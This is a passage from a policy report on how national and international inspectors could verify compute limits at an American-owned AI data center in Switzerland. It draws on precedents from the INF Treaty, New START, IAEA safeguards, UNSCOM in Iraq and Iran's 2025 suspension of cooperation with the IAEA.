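A quota on visits protects the inspected side from constant disruption, but equal quotas would work badly for AI. Only three of the more than 60 very large AI data centers are in China. If each side had 18 visits a year, American inspectors could go to each Chinese site six times, while Chinese inspectors probably could not reach every American site once. A fairer treaty might set the number of visits per site, or per 100,000 chips.

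New START inspectors reported to their own government and left a copy of the official inspection report with the other side. The two governments could discuss disagreements in a joint commission, but it could make decisions only if both agreed. In practice, each government judged for itself whether the other had complied. Under this arrangement, neither rival has to trust anyone else's inspectors, but other countries hear two versions of the facts and have no neutral account to compare them with.

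Reciprocal inspection is harder to arrange in Switzerland because each visit involves three governments. If Switzerland alone could refuse Chinese inspectors, the American company might have to admit someone whom the US government considered a spy. If the United States could also refuse inspectors, it could keep out the Chinese experts who best understood the hardware. One compromise would let the United States reject a fixed number of inspectors each year, while Switzerland could reject only those who posed a security or criminal threat to Switzerland.

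### Mixed national teams

American and Chinese officials could instead inspect as one team, so that both governments saw the same racks on the same day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed teams of this kind in a draft treaty published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on the largest training runs. Scher and colleagues say that they are not well versed in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

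The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations chips perform. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, while those below 10^22 would need no approval. For runs in between, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the data center and approve the run in writing before it started. Either could refuse or demand changes. The inspectors would also check that the training code used only methods on an approved list. They could not remove data or storage devices.

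The researchers calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take less than two minutes and would pass the upper limit in under three hours. Inspectors would therefore have to work at the Swiss facility permanently rather than visit a few times a year. If the Chinese inspector fell ill or lost a visa, a Swiss university that rented some of the chips could not begin even a modest training run until a replacement arrived.

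The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspicious sites in each country per year. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. The government requesting the inspection and the government being inspected would both have to approve the team.

It is unclear whether the government under inspection in the Swiss case would be Switzerland, which controls the territory, or the United States, whose company owns the machines. The quota, however, clearly applies by territory. A visit to the American company's data center would count toward Switzerland's 20 inspections, not the American 20, so every new host country would increase the number of times China could ask to inspect American companies.

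Requesting a challenge inspection might not be enough, because an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each one by consensus. The council would also decide, apparently by consensus, whether a country had broken the treaty. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American company's data center or a ruling against itself.

China would still have a good deal of evidence. The treaty's technical staff would have to give both governments everything they learned, and each government would run its own verification effort alongside theirs. No other country would have the same right, so Switzerland, for example, could host the inspections without ever seeing the full results.

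### An international inspectorate

Inspectors who work for an international organisation take their instructions from its head. The IAEA is the best-known example, and its standard agreement sets out step by step how an inspector gets into a country:

1. The agency's director general writes to the country with each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The country has 30 days to accept or refuse.
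3. If it refuses, the agency has to propose someone else. The country can also object later, after the inspector has started work, and the agreement does not require it to give a reason.
4. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors, the group of 35 governments that oversees the agency.

Before a routine visit, the agency normally tells the country which inspectors are coming. It gives at least 24 hours' notice for the most sensitive material and a week for the rest, but it can carry out some inspections without warning. Local officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the staff. Under a similar rule, inspectors at the Swiss facility would ask the owner's technicians to disconnect a rack, which would be safer than doing it themselves.

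The IAEA tells the inspected country what it found, but it generally may not pass the details to other governments. It can share some information with its Board and with staff who need it for their work. The MIRI draft's rule is almost the opposite. A bank that rented chips in Switzerland would prefer the IAEA's rule, while a Chinese official who didn't trust the inspectorate would prefer MIRI's.

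The IAEA also separates measurement from judgement. Its technical conclusion is the amount of nuclear material it could not account for, with the margin of error. Inspectors at a data center could similarly report that they could not account for 70 chips, give or take 20. The IAEA's Board decides what to do about the agency's conclusion. It can tell a country to take urgent action, and if the agency can't confirm that no material has gone missing, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council. A panel of three arbitrators can settle other disputes about the agreement, but it can't overturn the Board's findings.

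Belfield proposes creating a similar agency for AI in five phases. Governments' AI safety institutes would first test advanced models and then develop their international network. Next, governments would agree on safeguards at their AI summits and start to monitor whether countries followed them. They would try out data center audits and inspections only in the final phase. Under a separate agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips, which would give a host such as Switzerland a strong reason to cooperate. Belfield expects that building these institutions could take years or decades.

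No organisation yet exists to carry out these inspections, which is a practical obstacle. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One was a confidential list of all the hardware in a data center, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that countries send to the IAEA. Krawec rated its feasibility low because no central body has the power to demand it. A public database of news reports, patents and chip shipments scored much higher, since researchers could build one without any government's permission.

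A new inspectorate would also struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation also limits most staff to seven years, which makes the problem worse. An AI inspectorate could train technicians on ordinary salaries to count racks, but it would also need a few people who could recognise a disguised training run, and AI companies want those people most.

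### Nationality in an international body

International inspectors work for their organisation, but governments still consider their nationality when deciding whether to admit them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Iran's visa restrictions had by 2015 effectively kept out IAEA experts who came from certain countries. These countries were mostly Western and supplied the largest share of the agency's inspectors.

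The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers addressed inspectors' nationality. In its text, attached to the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231*, Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 inspectors within nine months, to issue long-term visas, and to "generally allow" inspectors from nations that had diplomatic relations with it. The United States had no such relations, and Canada had closed its embassy in Tehran in 2012. Abbas Araghchi, then Iran's deputy foreign minister, told members of parliament that "American and Canadian inspectors cannot be sent to Iran", according to The Jordan Times' *Iran says it will ban US experts from UN nuclear inspections*.

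The United States thus accepted a deal under which no Americans would inspect sites on the ground. It could do so partly because it trusted the IAEA, had allies whose citizens could serve as inspectors, and had its own intelligence on Iran. China might not accept an AI inspectorate that had no Chinese staff at an American data center.

A country can also use designation to punish other governments. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors whom the IAEA (2023) described as among its most experienced experts on uranium enrichment. Together with an earlier withdrawal, this removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors in Iran. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that the Iranian foreign ministry called the September withdrawal retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and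 Britain.

The IAEA's director general condemned Iran's decision to withdraw inspectors' designations, but the standard agreement allows it, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. The Board of Governors could have acted if it thought the refusals were impeding inspections. It took no action against Iran at its meeting that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. In 2025 Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency altogether.

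An AI treaty could make this tactic harder to use. It could let a country refuse candidates freely at the start, but allow later removals only for misconduct, or only after an equally qualified replacement had arrived. It could also limit how many inspectors a country may remove in a year. That limit would have to apply separately to specialists, because a country could disable the inspections by removing the only three inspectors who understood training software, even if it kept 40 others who count racks.

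Excluding Americans and Chinese from the inspectorate would look even-handed but would rule out many qualified candidates. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, and they base that estimate only on American and Chinese companies. Many of those researchers are citizens of other countries, so some could still apply. The owner of the Swiss facility might worry less about their nationality than about whether they used to work for a competitor and hoped to return.

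### Regional bodies and third states

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear organisation, has unusually strong powers over the companies it inspects. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission must consult a member state before sending an inspector there for the first time, but not before later visits. If anyone resists an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's highest court to order it, and the president must decide within three days. The Commission can also punish a company directly, in serious cases by taking away its nuclear material.

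The IAEA and Euratom share equipment and often visit sites together, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions, so countries outside Europe don't have to rely on Europeans inspecting one another. A similar arrangement could suit AI compute within the EU. It would be difficult to apply to an American and a Chinese data center in Switzerland, because no court has authority over all three governments.

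Argentina and Brazil offer a closer parallel. In 1991 the two countries, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, created a joint inspection body, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. The national authorities lend it their experts, and it sends each country's experts to inspect the other's sites. The inspectors follow the agency's instructions, but they come from the country with the most reason to look carefully.

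Each country appoints two of the four members of the commission that runs the agency, so both governments learn the results and neither can outvote the other. If one country seriously violates the agreement, the other may suspend it or withdraw. The IAEA also inspects, under an agreement with the two countries and their agency, and again reaches its own conclusions. An American-Chinese inspectorate could copy nearly all of this. But relations between Argentina and Brazil had been improving for years before they set up the agency, and a commission of two Americans and two Chinese would be much more likely to deadlock.

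The inspectors could also come from a country that has little stake in the race to build advanced AI. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, makes this case for Australia. A country with leading AI companies might go easy on them, or use inspections to steal their competitors' methods. Australia has no such companies. In 1996, when a single country was blocking negotiations on the nuclear test ban treaty, Australian diplomats helped to save it by taking the text to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the stations that monitor for nuclear tests.

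The article acknowledges that China is unlikely to see Australia as neutral, because Australia is allied with the United States. It therefore recommends that Australia contribute to a multilateral body, and suggests that it start by testing verification methods in some of its 160 data centers. Australia could fill some inspector posts, and countries closer to China could fill others. These inspectors would have one advantage over Swiss officials, because their governments would earn no tax revenue from the data center.

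### Staffing the Swiss inspections

The most promising arrangement for the Swiss facility combines several of these models. An international inspectorate could employ the team and keep the records, with both American and Chinese nationals on every visit, as in the Argentine-Brazilian system. Swiss officials could accompany them and use Swiss law to have locked doors opened. Each country would probably assume that the other's nationals would report to their own government even if their contracts forbade it, so the inspectorate should give these inspectors access only to what they need for the count.

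The inspectorate would need more candidates than posts. Suppose that Switzerland, the United States and China could each refuse names, and that each rejected one candidate in five without regard to the others' choices. The share that all three accepted would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The inspectorate would have to propose about 80 candidates to end up with 40 inspectors. If each of the three governments independently rejected half the candidates, the inspectorate would have to propose 320. The need for so many candidates is a good reason to limit refusals, or to let only Switzerland and the United States refuse inspectors at the American site.

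After each visit, all three governments could receive the same short report. It would list how many racks the inspectors opened, how many chips had matching serial numbers, and how many chips they could not account for. To match the serial numbers, the inspectorate would need records from the factory in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan through a three-way arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

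The parties would still need a way to resolve cases where the numbers didn't match. Under the Iran deal, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. If they failed, a commission of eight members had seven more days to advise on a solution, by consensus or with at least five votes. Iran then had three days to carry it out. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the votes, so together they could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

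China would not accept a commission with that membership for AI, and the United States would not accept the reverse. They might agree on one in which each had a vote and several countries acceptable to both held the rest. The 24-day period would also have to be shorter. Uranium can leave traces that inspectors detect long afterwards, but a company could truck away several racks of chips in an afternoon and leave nothing to test.

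Some customers would come from countries that had not joined the treaty. Suppose India did not join and an Indian company rented 5,000 of the Swiss chips. India could not keep inspectors out of the building, because Switzerland would make that decision. India would also have no say in choosing the inspectors and no right to see what they learned about the Indian company.

The MIRI draft would let such customers rent chips in countries that had joined, as long as inspectors could monitor the machines. The researchers add that governments could ban these rentals if necessary. Under a ban, the Swiss facility would lose business, and customers might move to uninspected data centers. Exempting the customers would be worse, because a company that wanted to train a forbidden model could rent the chips through a firm in a country outside the treaty.

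The owner could therefore make inspection a condition of every rental contract, whatever the customer's nationality. Customers who refused could still rent small groups of chips with connections too slow for a large training run. Indian customers would probably accept inspection by an international inspectorate with a duty of confidentiality more readily than inspection by Chinese or American officials. The treaty could also require the inspectorate to tell customers when it had examined their records, and give their governments a way to complain if the records leaked.

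## How have past inspections on foreign soil worked, and how did they end?

The closest precedent for Chinese inspectors at an American data center in Switzerland is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Under the treaty, Soviet officers inspected US missile bases in five West European countries, and American officers inspected Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The inspections ran for 13 years and ended on the planned date. Inspections in Iraq, Russia and Iran ended in a less orderly way.

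### A treaty between two countries, carried out in nine

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. All the US operating bases for these missiles were in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

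The host countries did not join the INF Treaty. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the Soviet Union had wanted a wider agreement that would also oblige West Germany to scrap its own missiles. The United States insisted on a treaty between the two superpowers. West Germany promised separately to destroy its missiles, but no INF inspector checked that it did. A US-Chinese deal modeled on the INF Treaty would cover American and Chinese data centers in Switzerland but not Swiss ones.

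A treaty between two countries could not bind the hosts, so the United States signed a second agreement with its five hosts three days later. *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), published by the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, sets out the terms. The hosts agreed to "facilitate" inspections on their territory but took on no other duties under the treaty. The United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for its bases. It also promised not to accept any change to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts unless they agreed.

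Each host country also promised the inspecting power that it would accept inspections. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) describes notes in which East Germany and Czechoslovakia accepted American inspections. The Soviet Union was exchanging identical notes with the five Western hosts. If Belgium had turned away a Soviet team, the Soviet Union could have complained to both Belgium and the United States.

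The same structure would suit the Swiss facility. The United States and China would sign the main treaty, the United States would make an agreement with Switzerland, and Switzerland would exchange notes with China. The US armed forces ran the missile bases, though, so the INF Treaty needed no separate law to bind a private owner.

### From the first message to the final report

The treaty text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), and the host agreement together specify a short-notice inspection almost hour by hour. A Soviet inspection of a US base in Western Europe went like this:

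1. **Names and visas.** The Soviet Union gave the United States a list of up to 200 inspectors, which the United States passed to the hosts. A host had 15 days to object, but only to people with a criminal record or a past expulsion. The United States then had to reject those people. The host issued visas to the others, valid for at least two years.
2. **Notice.** At least 16 hours before landing, the Soviet Union told the United States which airport the team would use and who was on it. The United States immediately told the host, which had 90 minutes to approve the flight plan once it received it.
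3. **Arrival.** Each host had one entry airport. Host and US officials could examine the inspectors' equipment together and lock up anything that had no use in the inspection.
4. **Choice of base.** Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team named the base it wanted to see. Within an hour, the United States had to stop missiles and launchers from leaving. The team had to reach the base within nine hours, by a route the host could choose.
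5. **Inspection.** Up to ten inspectors could spend 24 hours at the base, or 32 if the escorts agreed. The US escort team could include host officials. If the inspectors wanted a photograph, an escort took it with the inspectors' camera and each side kept a print.
6. **Report.** The team wrote a factual report before it left the base. Richter notes that neither inspectors nor escorts could judge whether a country had broken the treaty, because the governments kept that decision for themselves. The host could ask the United States for a briefing.

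Soviet inspectors had much the same immunity as diplomats, and nobody could search their papers. A host country could not prosecute an inspector who broke the rules unless the Soviet Union waived immunity, but it could have the United States disqualify that person. Hosts made almost all their requests to the Soviet Union through the United States. NATO allies accepted this, but Switzerland would probably want to deal with China directly, since passing its objections through the United States would make it look like an American agent.

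Copying this timetable would also create a problem if Switzerland had only one declared data center. Soviet inspectors kept some surprise by not naming the base until after they had landed, but the owner of a single Swiss site would know the destination as soon as the inspectors announced their flight. The owner could then remove hardware for at least 16 + 4 = 20 hours before having to stop, which is long enough to empty many racks. An AI treaty could prevent this by banning removals as soon as inspectors give their first notice.

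### Quotas and numbers

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five:

(3 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 185

No more than half of a year's inspections could take place in any one host country. West Germany, for example, could receive at most ten of the Soviet Union's 20 visits in 1989. Within that limit, the Soviet Union chose where to go, so a host could not plan far ahead. According to a paper from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, nobody could estimate how many of these visits Belgium would receive.

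The quotas did not cover other kinds of inspection. In the summer of 1988, each side checked the other's declarations at nearly all the listed sites. Inspectors later watched missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one missile plant in the other's country.

The United States carried out 540 inspections over the 13 years, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 311, for a total of 851. The US ambassador Steven Steiner gave these figures at a ceremony in Moscow, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), issued five days before the ceremony, lists 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet side. It looks like someone mistook the total for the American figure.

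Some published totals are higher because they include the monitoring at the two missile plants. A table from the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, lists 1,303 inspections up to June 1994, including 569 for plant monitoring.

Only some of these inspections took place in host countries. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, British ministers said Soviet inspectors could visit only the US facilities at two air bases, Greenham Common and Molesworth. The first 20 inspectors landed at Greenham Common in July 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988). By November 1990, Soviet teams had carried out eight inspections in five visits to Britain (Hansard, 1990). Germany recorded 74 inspections at 12 sites between 1989 and 1998. After reunification in October 1990, Germany had both American and Soviet sites, so its officials escorted inspectors from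 both countries.

Hosting inspections took a lot of work. Richter writes that hosts had to answer messages at any hour, have escorts ready at short notice, and set up new units in their armed forces and ministries. The United States created an agency with a budget of $120 million a year to carry out inspections and escort Soviet teams.

The most serious dispute Richter describes took place at Votkinsk, the Soviet missile plant where American inspectors watched the gates. In March 1989 Soviet officials refused to let the inspectors X-ray three railcars, because the two sides had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready for use. The US secretary of state complained, both governments sent experts, and after five days of meetings they agreed on how to use the scanner. Inspectors at a data center could expect similar arguments over any device they attached to a chip.

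The inspections also continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia in carrying out the treaty, and inspectors began landing in Minsk, Almaty and Kyiv.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on May 31, 2001, but the treaty's ban on missiles had no end date. When the United States and Russia began to accuse each other of violations after 2014, they had no recent inspection results to help settle the dispute. The treaty lapsed on August 2, 2019, six months after the United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). An AI treaty should therefore let inspections continue as long as its limits apply.

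### Foreign troops under the conventional forces treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, extended this kind of inspection to ordinary armies. It limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and Warsaw Pact countries could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Richter traces the treaty's inspection rules to the INF Treaty. Unlike under the INF Treaty, the host countries were full members and had their own inspection rights.

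Many of the tanks belonged to foreign armies, such as the US forces in Germany. The treaty divided responsibility between the host and the country that owned the equipment. If a base in Germany held only American equipment, the United States acted as the inspected country inside the base. Germany admitted the inspectors to the country, and both governments normally supplied escorts. If two countries kept equipment at the same base, each was responsible for its own.

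This rule would help in a data center where several companies kept their own machines. The United States could be responsible for an American company's machines and Germany for a German company's. It would help less with rented chips, because one company owns them but dozens of customers may use them in a single day.

The treaty also required each country to accept a certain number of inspections of its declared forces, wherever in the treaty area they were. An inspection of American tanks in Germany therefore counted toward the American quota, not the German one. This is fairer to hosts than the rule in MIRI's draft AI treaty, which would count visits to foreign-owned data centers against the host.

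The conventional forces treaty counted searches of undeclared sites by host country, which makes sense because the host controls those sites. The host could refuse a search, but then had to provide other assurance that no equipment limited by the treaty was there.

A dispute about foreign troops helped end the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The treaty required a host country's consent before another member could station forces there, but Russia kept troops in Georgia and Moldova against their governments' wishes. NATO countries refused to ratify an updated version until Russia withdrew those troops. Russia stopped taking part in December 2007, which ended inspections of its forces under the treaty. The other members continued to inspect one another for years, although many of them worried most about Russia's army. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members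 then suspended the treaty.

### Inspection and espionage in Iraq

The UN Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. It ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check the chemical, biological and missile work, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear work.

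Iraqi officials hid weapons and documents from the start. In September 1991, Iraqi forces surrounded a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not hand over papers about the nuclear programme. The inspections still achieved a great deal. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

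UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts, equipment and a US spy plane from governments. From 1996 its inspectors also listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to find out where they were moving hidden material. This was arguably part of the inspectors' job, but many of the same units protected Saddam Hussein, so learning how they hid weapons also meant learning how they guarded him.

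In January 1999, US officials told American newspapers that US spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. That March, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had hidden listening devices in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The newspaper said the devices had picked up Iraqi military communications for nearly three years without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. The US government maintained that its help had served the inspections.

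Much of the evidence came from unnamed officials and from former inspectors who had quarrelled with their superiors. The accounts differ over who knew what, but they agree that the United States used a UN inspection as cover to collect intelligence for itself. Enough US officials confirmed this that it is hard to doubt.

UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq ended in December 1998, when it withdrew its staff hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The targets included some of the security organisations that UNSCOM had studied. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

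*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies a theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to AI. They argue that the access that reassures one country can also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later war. This happened to Iraq. If China let American inspectors into its data centers, it would have reason to worry about what they learned of the power supply and the guards, even if they never touched a chip.

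The UN tried to repair the damage with a new commission, UNMOVIC. The UN employed and paid UNMOVIC's inspectors, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM much of its staff. The new head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them information in return. UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002, after a gap of almost four years. It had found no stockpiles of banned weapons by March 2003, when the United States invaded. The American search after the invasion found none either.

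Iraq saw inspectors as spies, and the US government did not believe inspectors whose findings contradicted its own intelligence. Putting inspectors on a UN payroll mainly addressed Iraq's suspicion.

Cameras would be an obvious place to hide spying equipment in a data center, as they were in Iraq. The INF rule that let the host and the owner examine the inspectors' equipment together would be a useful precaution, but harder to apply to modern electronics, since an examiner could easily overlook a listening device the size of a chip.

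### New START and the journey to the site

New START inspections took place only in the United States and Russia, but the inspectors depended on other countries to let them travel. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of Covid. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt.

Russia complained that Western sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine had closed airspace to Russian aircraft, and that its inspectors and aircrews had trouble getting visas, including for the countries they passed through. It said its inspectors therefore could not reach the United States, although American inspectors could still reach Russia. The US government replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from travelling, and offered to discuss the problem.

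The complaint had some basis, because Russian planes could not use much of the airspace between Moscow and Washington. But Russia seems to have had larger reasons. In November 2022 it postponed a meeting where the two sides could have worked on the travel problem. When Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, he mainly blamed US support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases.

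Russia said it would keep to the treaty's weapons limits. The United States could no longer check this on site, and later in 2023 it stopped giving Russia much of the information that the treaty required. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor. By then, neither country had inspected the other under the treaty for almost six years.

An inspection agreement should at least prevent travel problems from being used as an excuse to block inspections. Under the INF Treaty, hosts agreed flight routes in advance and gave the inspectors' aircraft standing clearance. Switzerland could not make all of these arrangements alone, because it is landlocked and every flight there must cross a neighbouring country. If the European Union closed its airspace to Chinese aircraft during a crisis, a Chinese team might be unable to get there even with valid Swiss visas. Switzerland's neighbours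 would also have to promise passage, or the inspectors would have to live in Switzerland.

### Iran's suspension in 2025

Iran had restricted the IAEA's work for years, for example by rejecting experienced inspectors in 2023. The worst break came in 2025. On June 12 the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on June 22 the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

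On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The law required approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council for future inspections and demanded guarantees for the safety of nuclear sites and scientists. The agency's remaining inspectors left the country two days later. Iranian officials said the agency's findings had given Israel an excuse to attack, and some accused it of passing secrets to Israel. The agency denied this. Iraq had made a very similar accusation against UNSCOM, but Iran produced much weaker evidence.

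Iran's inspection agreement with the agency contains no right to suspend it, so in the agency's view Iran still had to admit inspectors. In practice, Iran decided which sites they saw. A few inspectors returned in August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor. On September 9, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards wider inspections. Later that month, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, and Iran said the Cairo agreement no longer applied. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement in November, after the agency's Board demanded prompt information about the bombed sites and the uranium.

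The agency visited some undamaged sites during these months, but not the bombed enrichment plants. It had estimated that when the bombing began, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. It could no longer confirm where this material was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, before inspectors had returned to the bombed plants.

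In both Iraq and Iran, inspectors lost access around the time of an attack by countries that distrusted the inspected government. An international inspectorate cannot stop its member states from bombing the places it visits. Plan A would make the threat of attack part of the deal. A government that expected an attack would have a strong reason to expel the inspectors first, and its rival might take the expulsion as the signal to attack.

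### How data centers differ from missile bases

INF inspectors had an easier counting job than AI inspectors would. They could enter any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item, and could ignore smaller spaces. A server rack fits through an ordinary door and a single AI chip fits in a suitcase, so under the same rule, data center inspectors would have to look in nearly every cupboard.

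The count also had an end. In December 1988, General Roland Lajoie, head of the new US inspection agency, told a reporter in Latvia that "the missiles are all destroyed and the bases are empty", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Inspectors can check an empty base quickly, but a data center under an AI treaty would usually remain full, and its owner would replace chips every week.

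The greatest difference is that the INF Treaty banned objects, while an AI treaty would probably restrict what people do with permitted objects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast chips with sarin, a nerve gas with no civilian use. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which some older inspections never required.

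The INF Treaty did face one similar problem. The Soviet Union converted some bases from the banned SS-20 missile to the permitted SS-25, which it kept in a sealed canister. The Americans feared that a canister might hide an SS-20. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons.

In the summer of 1989, a US team measured both kinds at Soviet bases to establish standard readings. Inspectors could later compare a canister's readings with the standard, and if they differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings showed.

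The missile inspections worked because warheads inevitably emit neutrons and nobody could turn one type of missile into the other during an inspection. A chip, by contrast, can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one in minutes, and nobody has yet established a standard reading that would reveal a forbidden training run even if a determined owner tried to disguise it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have needed few changes since 1997, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. The INF record makes keeping inspection rules up to date look more manageable. According to the State Department, the two sides adopted 16 amendments to their detailed inspection procedures, more than one a year on average. But those amendments clarified specific arrangements, whereas an AI treaty might have to reconsider which kinds of training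 to restrict.

Satellites helped INF inspectors a great deal. The treaty banned both sides from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding missiles from them, except for normal cover within deployment areas. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment in their database of arms-control treaties, all in bilateral agreements. A satellite can show a data center's cooling equipment and perhaps whether it is running, but not which chips are inside or who is using them.

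The hosts' motives would also differ. Belgium and West Germany were allies of the United States, and the treaty removed both the nuclear missiles on their territory and others aimed at them. Switzerland would be accepting foreign machines, and any benefit to its security would be much less direct. Daley notes that a US-Chinese agreement would work only if other countries that host chips and cloud services cooperated. Some of those countries may see little reason to do so.

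Finally, the US government owned its missiles and could order its officers to open the gates. A data center has a private owner and customers who pay by the hour. If the Swiss facility had to stop all its chips during a 24-hour inspection, the owner would lose the $7.2 million in rent calculated earlier. Twenty inspections a year would cost $144 million. The treaty could avoid most of this loss by banning only the removal of hardware during a visit, so customers' jobs could continue while inspectors opened a few racks at a time.

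## How could several governments inspect a data center without taking its secrets?

Inspectors who open racks while the machines are running would come close to secrets belonging to the owner, its customers and several governments. Covers and agreed limits can keep inspectors from seeing most of these secrets. But someone or something has to examine the records to find out what the chips have been computing. Researchers propose having an isolated group of computers do this and report to inspectors little more than whether the owner followed the rules.

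### What an inspection could expose

| Secret | Who would a leak harm? | How could an inspection expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer that trained the model | Inspectors or their equipment gain access to storage or network cables |
| Training methods | The developer | Inspectors read code or job records, or talk to staff |
| Customer data | Customers, and the people their data describe | Inspectors read or rerun customers' jobs |
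| Chip designs | The designer and the factory | Inspectors take a chip away or examine it too closely |
| Security layouts | The owner and the host state | Inspectors learn where the guards, cameras and power lines are |
| Government work | The government that uses the machines | Inspectors learn which agency rents chips, how many and when |

These secrets need different kinds of protection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. No inspector could memorise that much data, but a pocket-sized drive could hold it. A new training method might fit in one sentence, which an inspector could remember. Searching inspectors at the exit would therefore protect the weights much better than the methods.

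Even without inspections, a rival state might steal an AI model's weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that no civilian AI data center is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills. The treaty's drafters should therefore ask how much easier inspections would make such a theft.

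### Why each added country raises the risk

Every government that sends inspectors adds people and equipment that could carry secrets out. Suppose each inspecting government had a 5% chance per year of obtaining a serious secret, independently of the others. With *n* governments, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.95^*n*

If each government independently had a 5% chance of taking secrets, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10% for two governments, 23% for five and 40% for ten. The 5% is only an illustration, and inspectors on a mixed team could lower the risk by watching one another. In a June 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that the owner's side could insist on such teams.

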